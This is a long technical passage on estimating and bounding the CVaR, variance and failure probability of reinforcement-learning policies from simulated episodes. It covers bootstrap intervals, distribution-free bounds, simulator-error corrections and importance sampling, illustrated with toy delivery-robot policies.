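### Why the estimate is optimistic on average

The average of B's estimated CVaRs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.358 × 94 + 0.377 × 54 + 0.264 × 14 = 57.8. The true value is 54, so the estimate is about 3.8 too high on average. The estimate is 40 too high when a sample has no failures and 40 too low when it has two or more, but having no failures is more likely.

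The same kind of error occurs for other distributions. From the formula for CVaR as a maximum, the estimate for returns is the highest value, over all thresholds t, of

t − (average of max(t − Rᵢ, 0)) / α.

If the evaluator knew the true VaR and used it as t, this expression would equal the true CVaR on average. Choosing the t that gives the highest value in each sample can only raise the result or leave it unchanged, so the estimated CVaR is optimistic on average. For costs, the formula is a minimum, so the estimate is too low on average, which is also optimistic.

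For policy B, fixing t at 94 would give an estimate of 94 minus 40 for each failure, which averages exactly 54. With three failures, this estimate would be −26. The usual estimate can't go below 14, because its tail contains only two episodes and a third failure is left out. All of the bias comes from samples with three or more failures.

Actuaries, who call CVaR the conditional tail expectation, have studied this bias. *Bias correction for estimated distortion risk measure using the bootstrap* proves that it affects a class of risk measures that includes CVaR. According to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Bootstrap Bias Correction for the Empirical CTE* (2010), the bias disappears as the sample grows but can be significant in small samples. For policy B at 10%, the bias falls from 3.8 with 20 episodes to 0.9 with 50 and 0.14 with 100, which is negligible beside the standard error of 17.

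At α = 5% the bias is much more persistent. B's true CVaR is 14, the worst return it can produce, so no estimate can be too low. With 100 episodes, the tail contains five observations. The estimate is exactly 14 in the 56% of samples with at least five failures and higher in the rest, so the average over all samples is 27.7. Even with 1,000 episodes, the bias is about 4.4. The standard error formula also fails, because B's VaR at 5% is not unique. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) explains that in such cases the estimated CVaR does not approach a normal distribution, however large the sample. An evaluator who suspects that a policy fails in about 5% of episodes should be careful with CVaR at 5%.

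*A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (2009) proves that CVaR has no unbiased estimator unless one assumes a particular shape for the distribution. To see why, suppose a policy returns 14 with an unknown probability p and 94 otherwise. In n episodes, the probability of each possible number of 14s is a polynomial in p, so the average value of any estimate is also a polynomial in p. But the true CVaR at 10% falls in a straight line from 94 to 14 as p rises from zero to 10%, and then stays at 14. No polynomial has a corner like this, so no estimate can be right on average for every p.

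Fixing the threshold in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an evaluator averages the episode costs above a fixed level and records zero if there are none. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) shows that this estimate is too low on average, by the true average cost above that level multiplied by the probability of seeing no such episode. If dropping a load costs 80 and happens in 5% of episodes, estimates from 20 episodes would average about 51 instead of 80.

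### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the sample as if it were the whole outcome distribution. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, describe how to use it for CVaR. For a 95% confidence interval, the steps are:

1. Draw n outcomes at random from the n observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
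2. Calculate the CVaR of this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 1,000.
4. Sort the resulting CVaRs and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The interval runs from the lowest remaining value to the highest.

The method needs no formula for the standard error, and the same steps work for the variance. But a resample can't contain an outcome worse than the worst one observed. If 20 episodes of policy B include no failures, every resample consists of 20 returns of 94. The interval for CVaR runs from 94 to 94, and the interval for the variance from zero to zero, regardless of the number of resamples.

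If the sample contains one failure, about 36% of resamples leave it out and about 26% include it at least twice. The interval therefore runs from 14 to 94, which includes the true CVaR of 54 but also every other value B's CVaR could take. *Interval Estimation of Actuarial Risk Measures* (Kaiser and Brazauskas, 2006) compares intervals for CVaR on average length as well as coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value. Length matters because an interval with excellent coverage can still be too wide to be useful.

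A common alternative is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the sample. This does even worse with 20 episodes of policy B. With one failure, the interval runs from −24 to 132, although B never returns more than 94. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero. It is also zero with two or more, because the sample VaR is then 14 and no return lies below it.

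For policy B, the coverage of both intervals can be calculated exactly:

| Episodes | Probability of no failures | Average estimate of CVaR | Coverage of the 1.96 interval | Coverage of the bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 57.8 | 38% | 64% |
| 50 | 8% | 54.9 | 82% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 54.1 | 85% | 96% |

*Both intervals should have a coverage of 95%. The bootstrap figures assume a very large number of resamples.*

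The bootstrap works reasonably well for B with 100 episodes, although about nine-tenths of its errors are optimistic. Its accuracy depends on how often B fails. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of not failing in 100 episodes, so its bootstrap coverage could not exceed 63%.

Evidence from time series also suggests that CVaR needs large samples. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) tested bootstrap intervals on simulated series in which the risk changes from one period to the next. In one setting with 500 observations, coverage was 15 to 20 percentage points too low. The study's overall assessment of the bootstrap is favourable, but it found that expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, needs larger samples than VaR to reach the intended coverage. These percentages don't carry over directly to episodes of a fixed policy, because such episodes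 are usually independent, which makes the problem simpler.

Evaluators can also use the bootstrap to correct the optimistic bias. They estimate the bias by subtracting the CVaR of the original sample from the average CVaR of the resamples, then subtract this bias from the original estimate. In *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, Kim and Hardy use an exact version that needs no random resampling. They show that it can improve estimates of CVaR and give a guideline for when to use it.

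For 20 episodes of policy B, the correction makes the estimate worse overall. It changes nothing when there are no failures. With one failure, it lowers the estimate from 54 to 50.2, and with two, from 14 to −6.5, far below any return that B can produce. The average estimate becomes 51.9, somewhat closer to the true value of 54 than before, but the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 31 to 38.

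A method can account for failures that did not occur in the sample only if it uses information from outside the sample. The bounds in the next section use the worst possible outcome, and the methods below assume a shape for the tail.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a way to estimate CVaR when very few observations lie beyond the VaR. One chooses a lower threshold u, so that more episodes exceed it, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they do. The curve has a scale σ, which here is not the standard deviation, and a shape ξ, which is larger for heavier tails. For costs, the estimate is then

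CVaR ≈ VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − u)) / (1 − ξ)

which requires ξ to be below 1, since otherwise the mean is infinite. Choosing u is difficult. If it is too high, few episodes remain for fitting the curve, and if it is too low, the curve may not match the tail.

In their 2019 paper, Troop and colleagues compared this method with the ordinary average at α = 0.1%. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each distribution, with up to 5,000 simulated costs each time. In most cases the fitted curve was less accurate than the ordinary average at first and became more accurate as the sample grew. When ξ is close to 1, dividing by 1 − ξ can produce an enormous CVaR, so they rejected any fit with ξ above 0.9.

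Their 2021 paper adds a correction for the mismatch between the curve and the true tail. At α = 0.2%, the corrected method had the smallest typical error in all but a few simulations, and the exceptions all used 5,000 observations. At that size the tail contains only ten observations, the same number as with 100 episodes at α = 10%. The method's 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage for most of the distributions tested, but only 73% for one of them, even with 50,000 observations. All of these distributions were heavy-tailed, the type for which the method should help most.

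The approach relies on the assumption that moderately bad episodes indicate how bad the rarest ones can be. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot whose cost rises gradually with the time it spends near hazards. The approach would not help with policy B, because an ordinary return of 94 gives no indication of what happens when the robot drops its load.

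## Bounds that hold for any outcome distribution

Twenty episodes of policy B may well include no failures, in which case the standard error and the bootstrap both show no uncertainty. A distribution-free bound avoids this error. It is a limit calculated from the observed episodes that holds with a stated probability for any outcome distribution. The episodes must be independent runs of one fixed policy, and the evaluator must choose their number in advance. To bound CVaR, the evaluator must also know how bad an episode can be.

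The useful bound is an upper bound for costs and a lower bound for returns. Below, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, so 95% confidence means δ = 5%.

### Why CVaR needs a limit on the worst outcome

Suppose a policy's loss is at most 40 in each of 1,000 episodes. A second policy behaves identically, except that one episode in 100,000 ends in a catastrophe with loss K. About 99% of 1,000-episode samples from the second policy contain no catastrophe, so they look just like samples from the first.

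The catastrophe adds roughly K/100,000 to the mean cost and K/10,000 to the CVaR at 10%. If K is 10 million, the CVaR rises by about 1,000. A large enough K would push the true mean or CVaR above any upper bound an evaluator calculates from the sample. Vincent and colleagues use this argument to show that any such bound requires an assumption about the tail.

VaR does not have this problem, because the size of K does not affect the edge of the tail. The catastrophe's probability shifts that edge by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

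In simulation, the limit on cost often follows from the task. In Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, for example, the cost is at most 1 per step and 1,000 per episode. If a task has no natural limit, Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping the cost at a chosen maximum. The bound then applies only to the clipped cost, where costs above the maximum count as equal to it.

### Bounding VaR and failure probability

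One of the observed costs can serve as an upper bound on VaR. For example, the highest cost from 29 episodes is an upper bound on the VaR at 10% with at least 95% confidence. It is below the VaR only if all 29 costs are, and each is below it with probability at most 90%, so the probability that they all are is at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 episodes, that probability could be 5.2%, which is slightly too high for 95% confidence.

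With more episodes, the evaluator can use a cost further down the list as the bound. The kth-lowest cost is below the VaR only if at least k costs are below it, and the binomial distribution gives the largest possible probability of this. The evaluator picks the smallest k for which that probability is at most 5%. With 100 episodes and α = 10%, the bound is the fifth-highest cost. Statisticians have known this method since 1945, and Vincent and colleagues apply it to learned policies.

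A similar bound applies to failure probability. If a policy fails k times in n episodes, the upper bound is the highest failure probability that gives at least a 5% chance of k or fewer failures. For 100 episodes, the bound is 3.0% with no failures and 10.2% with five.

### Deriving the CVaR bound

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived an upper bound on CVaR that Vincent and colleagues later restated in a simpler form with their own proof. If M is the worst possible cost, the steps are:

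1. For every cost x, find the share of the n episodes that cost x or less.
2. Subtract ε = √(−ln δ / (2n)) from each share, replacing negative results with zero.
3. This leaves a probability of ε unassigned. Put it all on the worst possible cost, M.
4. Calculate the CVaR of the resulting distribution.

Step 2 relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the observed shares exceed the true probabilities by no more than ε at every cost simultaneously. When this holds, the lowered shares are no higher than the true probabilities, so the new distribution gives at least as much probability as the true one to costs above any given value. Its quantiles are therefore at least as high, and so is its CVaR, which is an average of quantiles.

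In effect, the method takes the cheapest fraction ε of the episodes and pretends that they had the worst possible cost. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, write the same bound as a weighted average:

upper bound = (ε/α) × M + (1 − ε/α) × (observed CVaR at α − ε)

With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 3.9%. At α = 10%, the bound assigns the worst possible cost, M, to 3.9 percentage points of the tail and uses roughly the 61 highest-cost observed episodes for the other 6.1. If those episodes have an average cost of 50 and M is 1,000, the bound is 0.387 × 1,000 + 0.613 × 50, or about 418.

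*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects two errors in the published paper. The first is a wrong index in the formula that defines CVaR, which to Thomas's knowledge does not affect the later results. The second matters more to anyone using the bound. The upper bound depends directly on the worst possible cost but not on the lowest possible cost. The paper had claimed that the bound does not depend on the worst possible cost and therefore works well when that cost is very high but rarely occurs.

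A lower bound on the CVaR of costs can show that a policy is too risky, and it usually needs no limit on the worst cost. In Pariente and Indelman's version, the evaluator discards the highest-cost fraction ε of the episodes and averages the next fraction α. With 1,000 episodes and α = 10%, the evaluator discards about 39 episodes and averages the next 100.

### How many episodes the bound needs

The upper bound is informative only if ε is smaller than α. Otherwise it assigns the worst possible cost to the whole tail and equals M. The minimum number of episodes is therefore −ln δ / (2α²), rounded up. The table compares this minimum with those for VaR and for an earlier CVaR bound from Brown (2007).

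| Tail fraction α | VaR bound | CVaR bound, Thomas and Learned-Miller | CVaR bound, Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 | 205 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 | 410 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 | 2,048 |

*Minimum number of episodes for an informative bound at 95% confidence.*

Brown's method adds a margin to the estimated CVaR. Pariente and Indelman give this margin as the range of possible costs multiplied by √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn)). The minimum in the table is the number of episodes at which the margin becomes smaller than that range. Halving α doubles the minimum for Brown's bound but quadruples it for Thomas and Learned-Miller's.

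Brown's bound is better for small tails, but it requires a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply to policy B or to any task where the cost is a count of violations. Thomas and Learned-Miller found that their upper bound was significantly tighter in most of their tests, although it can be looser.

The bound can still be loose when the number of episodes exceeds the minimum. At α = 10%, the worst possible cost has a weight of 87% in the bound with 200 episodes, 39% with 1,000 and 12% with 10,000. The weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

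### A simpler bound that is sometimes tighter

The minimum of 150 episodes applies to Thomas and Learned-Miller's method, not to CVaR bounds in general. One can also combine the VaR bound with the minimisation formula for CVaR. Let H be the highest cost in n episodes. With 95% confidence, the probability of a cost above H is at most p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Such an episode can cost at most M, so using H as the threshold in the minimisation formula gives

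CVaR_α(C) ≤ H + (p/α) × (M − H)

whenever p is below α. At α = 10%, this bound is informative from 29 episodes. The weight on the worst possible cost is 30% with 100 episodes and only 3% with 1,000, but the rest of the weight is on the highest observed cost instead of an average.

The next table gives the bounds from both methods for policies A and B, assuming that no episode can return less than 0. Because the outcomes are returns, the bounds are lower limits on CVaR, so higher values are tighter.

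| Episodes | A: Thomas and Learned-Miller | A: worst observed return | B: Thomas and Learned-Miller | B: worst observed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 42.3 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 8.1 | 51.1 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 58.2 | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 52.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 14.0 |
| True CVaR at 10% | 60 | 60 | 54 | 54 |

*Lower bounds at 95% confidence, for samples in which B fails in exactly 5% of episodes.*

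The simpler method is much better for A because A's bad episodes all return 60. For B, its bound can never rise above 14 because it treats the whole tail as failures. Thomas and Learned-Miller's method eventually does better because it accounts for the ordinary episodes that make up half of B's tail.

A third option is available if the evaluator can name a sensible threshold before the test. Suppose they count any return below 90 as a failure. With 50 failures in 1,000 episodes, the failure probability is at most 6.3% at 95% confidence. B's CVaR is then at least 90 − (0.063/0.1) × 90, or about 33, nearly twice the 17.6 in the table.

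The evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results. Calculating two 95% bounds and keeping the better one gives less than 95% confidence. Calculating each at 97.5% keeps the overall confidence at 95% or higher. Picking the best of several policies by their bounds requires a similar correction.

Unlike the bootstrap, these methods account for possible failures that are missing from the sample. If B never fails in 50 episodes, its estimated CVaR is 94, but the simpler bound is 39, below the true value of 54.

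### Testing a policy against a budget

An evaluator can use a test that accepts a policy only if the upper bound on its risk is within the budget. Vincent and colleagues prove that the probability of this test accepting an over-budget policy is at most δ. The test does not guarantee how often it will accept a policy that is within budget.

They illustrated this with Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robot's body had to stay within a certain range of heights in at least 70% of episodes. They generated 20 policies from random actions and tested each one 1,000 times at 80% confidence, with ten new episodes per test. The policies that missed the requirement passed in fewer than 20% of tests, as the theory guarantees.

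Under these rules, a policy passes if it fails at most once in ten episodes. A policy that succeeds in 80% of episodes, well above the requirement, would pass only 38% of the time. With more episodes, the test would accept good policies more often.

A high worst possible cost makes a CVaR budget much harder to certify. In the running tasks, the budget is 25 and an episode can cost up to 1,000. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 100 episodes. At 95% confidence, up to 3.0% of its episodes could still cost 1,000, so the simpler bound on its CVaR at 10% is about 295, almost twelve times the budget. Certifying the budget would take 1,197 zero-cost episodes with the simpler method and 239,659 with Thomas and Learned-Miller's.

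Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound whose margin shrinks when the observed CVaR is small. They designed it for choosing among models during learning, but it also applies to a single fixed policy. If every observed cost is zero, their bound limits the CVaR at 10% to 34% of the worst possible cost with 1,000 episodes and 3.5% with 10,000. Under the same condition, Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound gives 39% and 12%, and the simpler bound gives 3% and 0.3%.

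### The check in MuJoCo

Vincent and colleagues also checked whether their bounds hold in practice. They tested the CVaR bound on a simulated swimming robot that followed a fixed sequence of 20 actions from a slightly random starting position. They calculated the bound from 100 episodes and repeated this 1,000 times with new episodes. They used an estimate from 10,000 further episodes in place of the true CVaR.

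The bound exceeded this value at least as often as guaranteed. Vincent and colleagues describe their bounds on CVaR and the mean as somewhat loose with 100 episodes, and those on VaR and failure probability as quite tight. Their CVaR bound was still tighter than the earlier bounds they compared it with.

The check used 80% confidence and the worst 30% of episodes, which is much less demanding than the examples above, so the worst possible cost has a weight of about 30%. At 95% confidence and α = 10%, the same 100 episodes would have given no information, because ε would have been 12%, which is larger than α. The check also clipped costs to a narrow range, which tightens the bound. It confirms that the bound is valid but does not show that 100 episodes are enough for a demanding safety requirement.

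### When the worst cost is unknown

Some bounds replace the limit on the worst cost with an assumption about the tail. Prashanth and colleagues consider two cases:

- **Light tails:** the probability of a cost above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. Normal and exponential distributions have this property.
- **Heavy tails:** very high costs can be more common, but the average of |C|^p is below a known number u for some p between 1 and 2. For p = 2, this amounts to a limit on the average squared cost.

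In both cases, they prove that the probability of a given error in the estimated CVaR falls exponentially as the number of episodes grows. This is useful for designing algorithms, but an evaluator can't calculate a numerical bound from it because the formulas contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, such as how densely outcomes are concentrated near the VaR. The proofs also assume a continuous distribution, so again they don't apply to policy B.

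Mhammedi and colleagues provide bounds with explicit constants for light-tailed costs. To use them, the evaluator has to know how quickly the tail falls, and a sample without rare accidents gives little evidence of that. If an episode has a time limit and a maximum cost per step, its maximum total cost is usually easier to justify than an assumption about the tail.

### Allowing for simulator error

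All of these bounds describe the policy in the simulator. Vincent and colleagues extend them to the real world by assuming a limit d on the simulator's error. For every x, the simulated probability of a cost of x or less may exceed the real probability by at most d. Errors in the other direction don't matter, because they make the simulator overestimate costs.

To correct the CVaR bound, the evaluator adds d to ε. At α = 10%, an error of d = 0.02 moves another 20 percentage points of weight to the worst cost (0.02/0.10 = 0.2) and raises the minimum number of episodes from 150 to 235. With the same error, the VaR bound at 10% becomes the uncorrected bound at 8%, and the bound on failure probability allows for a real failure rate up to 2 percentage points above the simulated one.

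More simulation can't reduce the part of the weight that comes from d. With an error of d = 0.02 and a worst possible cost of 1,000, the CVaR bound stays above 200 even if every simulated episode has zero cost. To certify a budget of 25, d would have to be below 0.0025.

Ignoring the simulator's error is particularly risky in large evaluations, because the bound's safety margin shrinks as episodes are added. If an evaluator calculates a 95% bound without the correction and d is 0.02, Vincent and colleagues' formula gives a guaranteed confidence of only 83% with 200 episodes and 50% with 1,000. With 10,000 episodes there is no guarantee, because the error exceeds the margin.

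Vincent and colleagues tested the correction for failure probability by changing how much the robot's starting position varied. The corrected bounds held at least as often as guaranteed whenever the difference between simulated and real episodes was within the allowed amount. For VaR, they tested only the uncorrected bound, and its confidence never fell below the level their formula guarantees. Both the "simulated" and "real" episodes came from MuJoCo, so the tests don't show how much simulation would differ from a physical robot. They acknowledge that this difference may be hard to specify.

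Pariente and Indelman prove the same correction for a related problem, in which a simpler distribution replaces one that is slow to sample. In their experiment, a single normal distribution replaced a mixture of five, and they estimated the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions by sampling from both. Sampling the simpler distribution and calculating the bounds was about three times as fast as estimating the mixture's CVaR directly. Evaluators could do the same with a fast and a slow simulator, although the estimated difference would have some error.

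Using real trials to measure the difference is much less practical. Even if the real and simulated results matched perfectly, the same inequality would require 3,745 real trials to establish an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence. With that many trials, the simulator would not improve the bound, because applying Thomas and Learned-Miller's method directly to the real trials gives one at least as tight.

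An evaluator who knows how often the simulator's assumptions fail can also bound the error. If the simulator is inaccurate for at most 5% of real episodes, the simulated and real cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.05. Suppose B fails only on wet floors, which the simulator omits, and records show that at most 5% of deliveries involve a wet floor. If the worst possible return is 0 and 10,000 simulated episodes all return 94, the uncorrected lower bound on CVaR at 10% is 82.5, far above the true value of 54. Adding 0.05 to ε lowers the bound to 35.5, which is valid even though the evaluator has never seen a failure.

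## Learning more about bad episodes from the same budget

When scenarios occur in the simulator as often as in real use, 95% of policy B's episodes are successful deliveries, and an evaluator learns little about its failures from them. Running difficult scenarios more often produces more failures from the same number of episodes, but the evaluator must then correct the estimates for the changed frequencies. Other methods extrapolate from moderately bad episodes or reuse episodes from another policy. All these methods rely on extra information or assumptions, and their estimates can be badly wrong if these are mistaken.

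### Weighting difficult scenarios

Importance sampling means running some scenarios more often than they really occur, then giving each episode a weight:

weight = true probability of its scenario / probability with which the evaluator samples it

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) recommends this for situations that ordinary simulation rarely reaches. The weights keep an estimated average, such as a failure probability, correct over many repetitions.

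Suppose again that the floor is wet in 5% of deliveries and that B drops its load in exactly those deliveries. If the evaluator makes the floor wet in half of the simulated episodes, each wet episode gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each dry one gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Twenty episodes then contain about ten failures instead of one.

To calculate the CVaR of returns from n weighted episodes:

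1. Sort the episodes from worst to best.
2. Add up their weights until the total reaches αn, counting only as much of the last episode's weight as is needed.
3. Multiply each return by its counted weight, add the results and divide by αn.

With ten wet and ten dry episodes and α = 10%, αn is 2. The ten failures have a total weight of 1, and ordinary episodes supply the other 1, so the estimate is (1 × 14 + 1 × 94) / 2 = 54, which is the true value.

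For the variance, let m be the weighted mean, Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ. The estimate is

Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − m)² / Σ wᵢ

which here is (1 × 76² + 19 × 4²) / 20 = 304, again the true value.

Both estimates are exact because the floor determines B's return and the evaluator ran ten episodes of each kind. If the simulator instead picks a wet floor with probability one half, the number of wet episodes varies, and each additional wet episode lowers the estimated CVaR by 4.

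| How the evaluator samples 20 episodes | Average number of failures | Chance of no failures | Standard deviation of estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 1 | 36% | 31 |
| Wet floor with probability one half | 10 | one in a million | 8.9 |
| Exactly ten wet and ten dry | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Wet floor with probability one half, but failures unrelated to the floor | 1 | 36% | 37 |

Ordinary sampling would need about 380 episodes to reach the 8.9 in the second row. In the last row, the guess is wrong and failures are equally common on wet and dry floors. Sampling more wet floors then produces no extra failures, and weighting the few that occur by either 0.1 or 1.9 makes the estimate less precise than under ordinary sampling.

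Some programs replace αn with α times the sum of the weights, so the weighted shares always add to one. This often makes estimates more stable, but for B with random floors it nearly doubles the standard deviation, from 8.9 to 17.

All these calculations assume the 5% is correct. If wet floors are actually twice as common, every weight is wrong, and running more episodes won't correct the error.

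### When a few weights dominate

A poorly chosen sampling distribution can give worse estimates than ordinary sampling. Suppose the evaluator expects trouble in narrow aisles and samples them so heavily that the floor is wet in only 0.5% of the simulated episodes. Each wet episode then has a weight of 0.05/0.005 = 10. In 100 episodes there is a 61% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 0.6% under ordinary sampling. If exactly one failure occurs, it counts as ten, which fills the whole tail and lowers the estimated CVaR to 14. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the same problem in estimating failure probabilities, where a poor match between the sampled and true distributions makes the weights highly variable and the estimates inaccurate.

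A simple safeguard is to sample a fixed share ε of the episodes from the true distribution and calculate every weight from the resulting mixture. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, so reserving 20% of the episodes keeps every weight at or below 5.

Evaluators often summarise the weights by the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one dominates. A very low value is a useful warning, but the effective sample size doesn't measure the precision of a tail estimate. It is only 11 for ten wet and ten dry episodes, although these provide much more information about B's failures than 20 ordinary episodes would. The weights are uneven because the failures, which matter most, are deliberately over-represented.

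### Searching for difficult scenarios

The evaluator may not know which scenarios cause failures. The cross-entropy method searches for them by repeatedly adjusting how often each scenario occurs. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to choose training episodes for policies that maximise CVaR. Their version works as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current scenario frequencies.
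2. Select the episodes with returns at or below a threshold. The threshold is the edge of the worst 20% of the batch or the estimated VaR under the true frequencies, whichever is higher.
3. Set the new frequencies to match the scenarios in the selected episodes, using the importance weights.
4. Repeat with the new frequencies.

The 20% rule ensures enough episodes to learn from at the start, when few belong to the true tail. The aim is to sample scenarios from a distribution as close as possible to their distribution in the worst fraction α of ordinary episodes.

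For policy B, this procedure would leave the share of wet floors at 5%, because the threshold of 94 selects every episode in the batch. Splitting ties solves the problem, as it did for CVaR itself. In a typical batch of 400 episodes, the worst 80 contain all 20 failures, so the next batch has wet floors in 25% of episodes. That batch contains about 100 failures with a weight of 0.2 each. These failures make up half of the true worst tenth, and the share of wet floors settles at 50%, the figure used in the example above.

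In one of Greenberg and colleagues' tasks, a driving game, a car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver makes 20 random decisions, each with a 0.2% chance of being an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes include one. The search learned to sample emergency brakes and turns more often. The mean return of the sampled episodes then roughly matched the CVaR at 1% under the true frequencies.

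An evaluator who borrows this method should make two changes. First, because the policy stays fixed during evaluation, the evaluator can finish the search beforehand and should use only new episodes for the final estimate. Second, the evaluator should not limit the weights. Greenberg and colleagues limit theirs to between 1/5 and 5 to stabilise training, but the same limits would raise each failure's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 and double B's apparent failure rate. With ten failures in 20 episodes, the estimated CVaR would fall from 54 to 14.

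The difficult scenarios also depend on the policy. In a maze where a guard sometimes charges a large toll on the short route, Greenberg and colleagues' search first sampled high tolls. Once the policy learned to take the long route, the toll no longer affected its return, and the search gradually returned to sampling tolls at their original frequencies. A set of difficult scenarios found for one policy may therefore reveal little about another.

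### Importance sampling in recent robot evaluations

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure how often robots fail. They trained a small neural network to score the risk of failure in each scenario, then sampled scenarios with high scores more often. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every possible scenario has some chance of being sampled and the importance weights are correct.

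In one test, He and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground. Its original policy had an estimated failure rate of 0.036%, so 119,920 ordinary episodes would have contained about 43 failures. The weighted evaluation contained at least 681. Their improved policy had an estimated failure rate of 0.015%.

They also ran 50 trials with a physical robot that had to put a banana on a plate. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. About 140 ordinary trials would give an interval of the same width, even though the effective sample size was only 12.4. However, the interval comes from the bootstrap, which cannot account for a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in the 50 trials.

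These evaluations estimated failure rates, not CVaR. An evaluator who also recorded each episode's return or cost could use the same weights to estimate CVaR.

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* estimates CVaR directly, but needs a simulator that can start from any chosen situation. It works in three stages:

1. A pilot study samples every combination of situation and action equally often and fits a model of what happens next.
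2. The model shows how much the uncertainty about each combination contributes to the uncertainty about CVaR.
3. Most of the remaining budget goes to the combinations that contribute most.

In CliffWalking, a small grid world where the agent can slip off a cliff, this reduced the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76% compared with running complete episodes for the same number of simulated steps.

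The pilot study doesn't always reduce the error. In an artificial problem where one of ten combinations accounted for all the uncertainty about the tail, the error was 16% to 22% of the error from splitting the budget equally. When all ten mattered equally, it was 4.3 to 5.4 times the equal split's error. A more cautious variant, which bases half of the allocation on how often the policy visits each situation, had 27% to 37% of the equal split's error in the first case and 1.5 to 2 times in the second. The method also assumes a limited number of distinct situations and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot with continuous joint angles.

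### Extrapolating beyond the worst observed episode

Importance sampling needs a simulator that can produce the failures. An evaluator without one can extend the tail curve from extreme value theory, described earlier, to outcomes that haven't occurred. The fit has the same scale σ and shape ξ at every tail fraction, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, so a single fit gives the CVaR for any smaller α. If a share ζ of episodes costs more than the threshold u, the estimated VaR is

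VaR_α(C) = u + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1)

or u + σ ln(ζ/α) when ξ is zero. The estimated CVaR then follows from the formula given earlier for a fitted tail.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes cost more than 50, and the fitted scale is 20. The table shows the estimated CVaR for three shapes.

| Tail fraction α | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | 148 | 209 |
| 0.1% | 162 | 264 | 526 |
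| 0.01% | 208 | 448 | 1,321 |

The shapes give estimates that differ by less than a factor of two at 1%, where the sample contains ten tail episodes. At 0.01%, where the sample contains almost no episodes, the estimates differ by a factor of more than six. It is barely possible to tell the shapes apart from the data, because an estimate of ξ = 0.2 from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.12. The figure of 1,321 is also impossible if an episode has 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1 per step, since the total cannot exceed 1,000.

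The choice of threshold also affects the estimate. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) chooses it automatically with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. These tests can reject a curve that doesn't match the observed costs, but they can't check the curve beyond the largest observed cost. When the simulator can produce the dangerous conditions, running episodes under those conditions is usually more convincing than extrapolating.

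### Reusing episodes from another policy

Evaluators sometimes have a log of episodes from an old policy and want to know how a new policy would have performed. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang et al., 2021) presents a method for tasks with one decision per episode. The method weights each episode by the new policy's probability of choosing the logged action, divided by the old policy's probability. The evaluator uses the weights to estimate the new policy's whole outcome distribution, then calculates CVaR, variance or other measures from it.

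Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a corridor, where its return is always 90, and a courtyard, where its return is 98 in 90% of episodes and 18 in the rest. Both routes have a mean return of 90. The old policy chose each route half the time, and the new one would choose the courtyard 20% of the time. Courtyard episodes therefore have a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and corridor episodes have a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

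| Return | Logged episodes | Total weight under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50 | 20 |
| 90 | 500 | 800 |
| 98 | 450 | 180 |
| **Mean** | 90 | 90 |
| **Variance** | 288 | 115 |
| **CVaR at 10%** | 54 | 75.6 |

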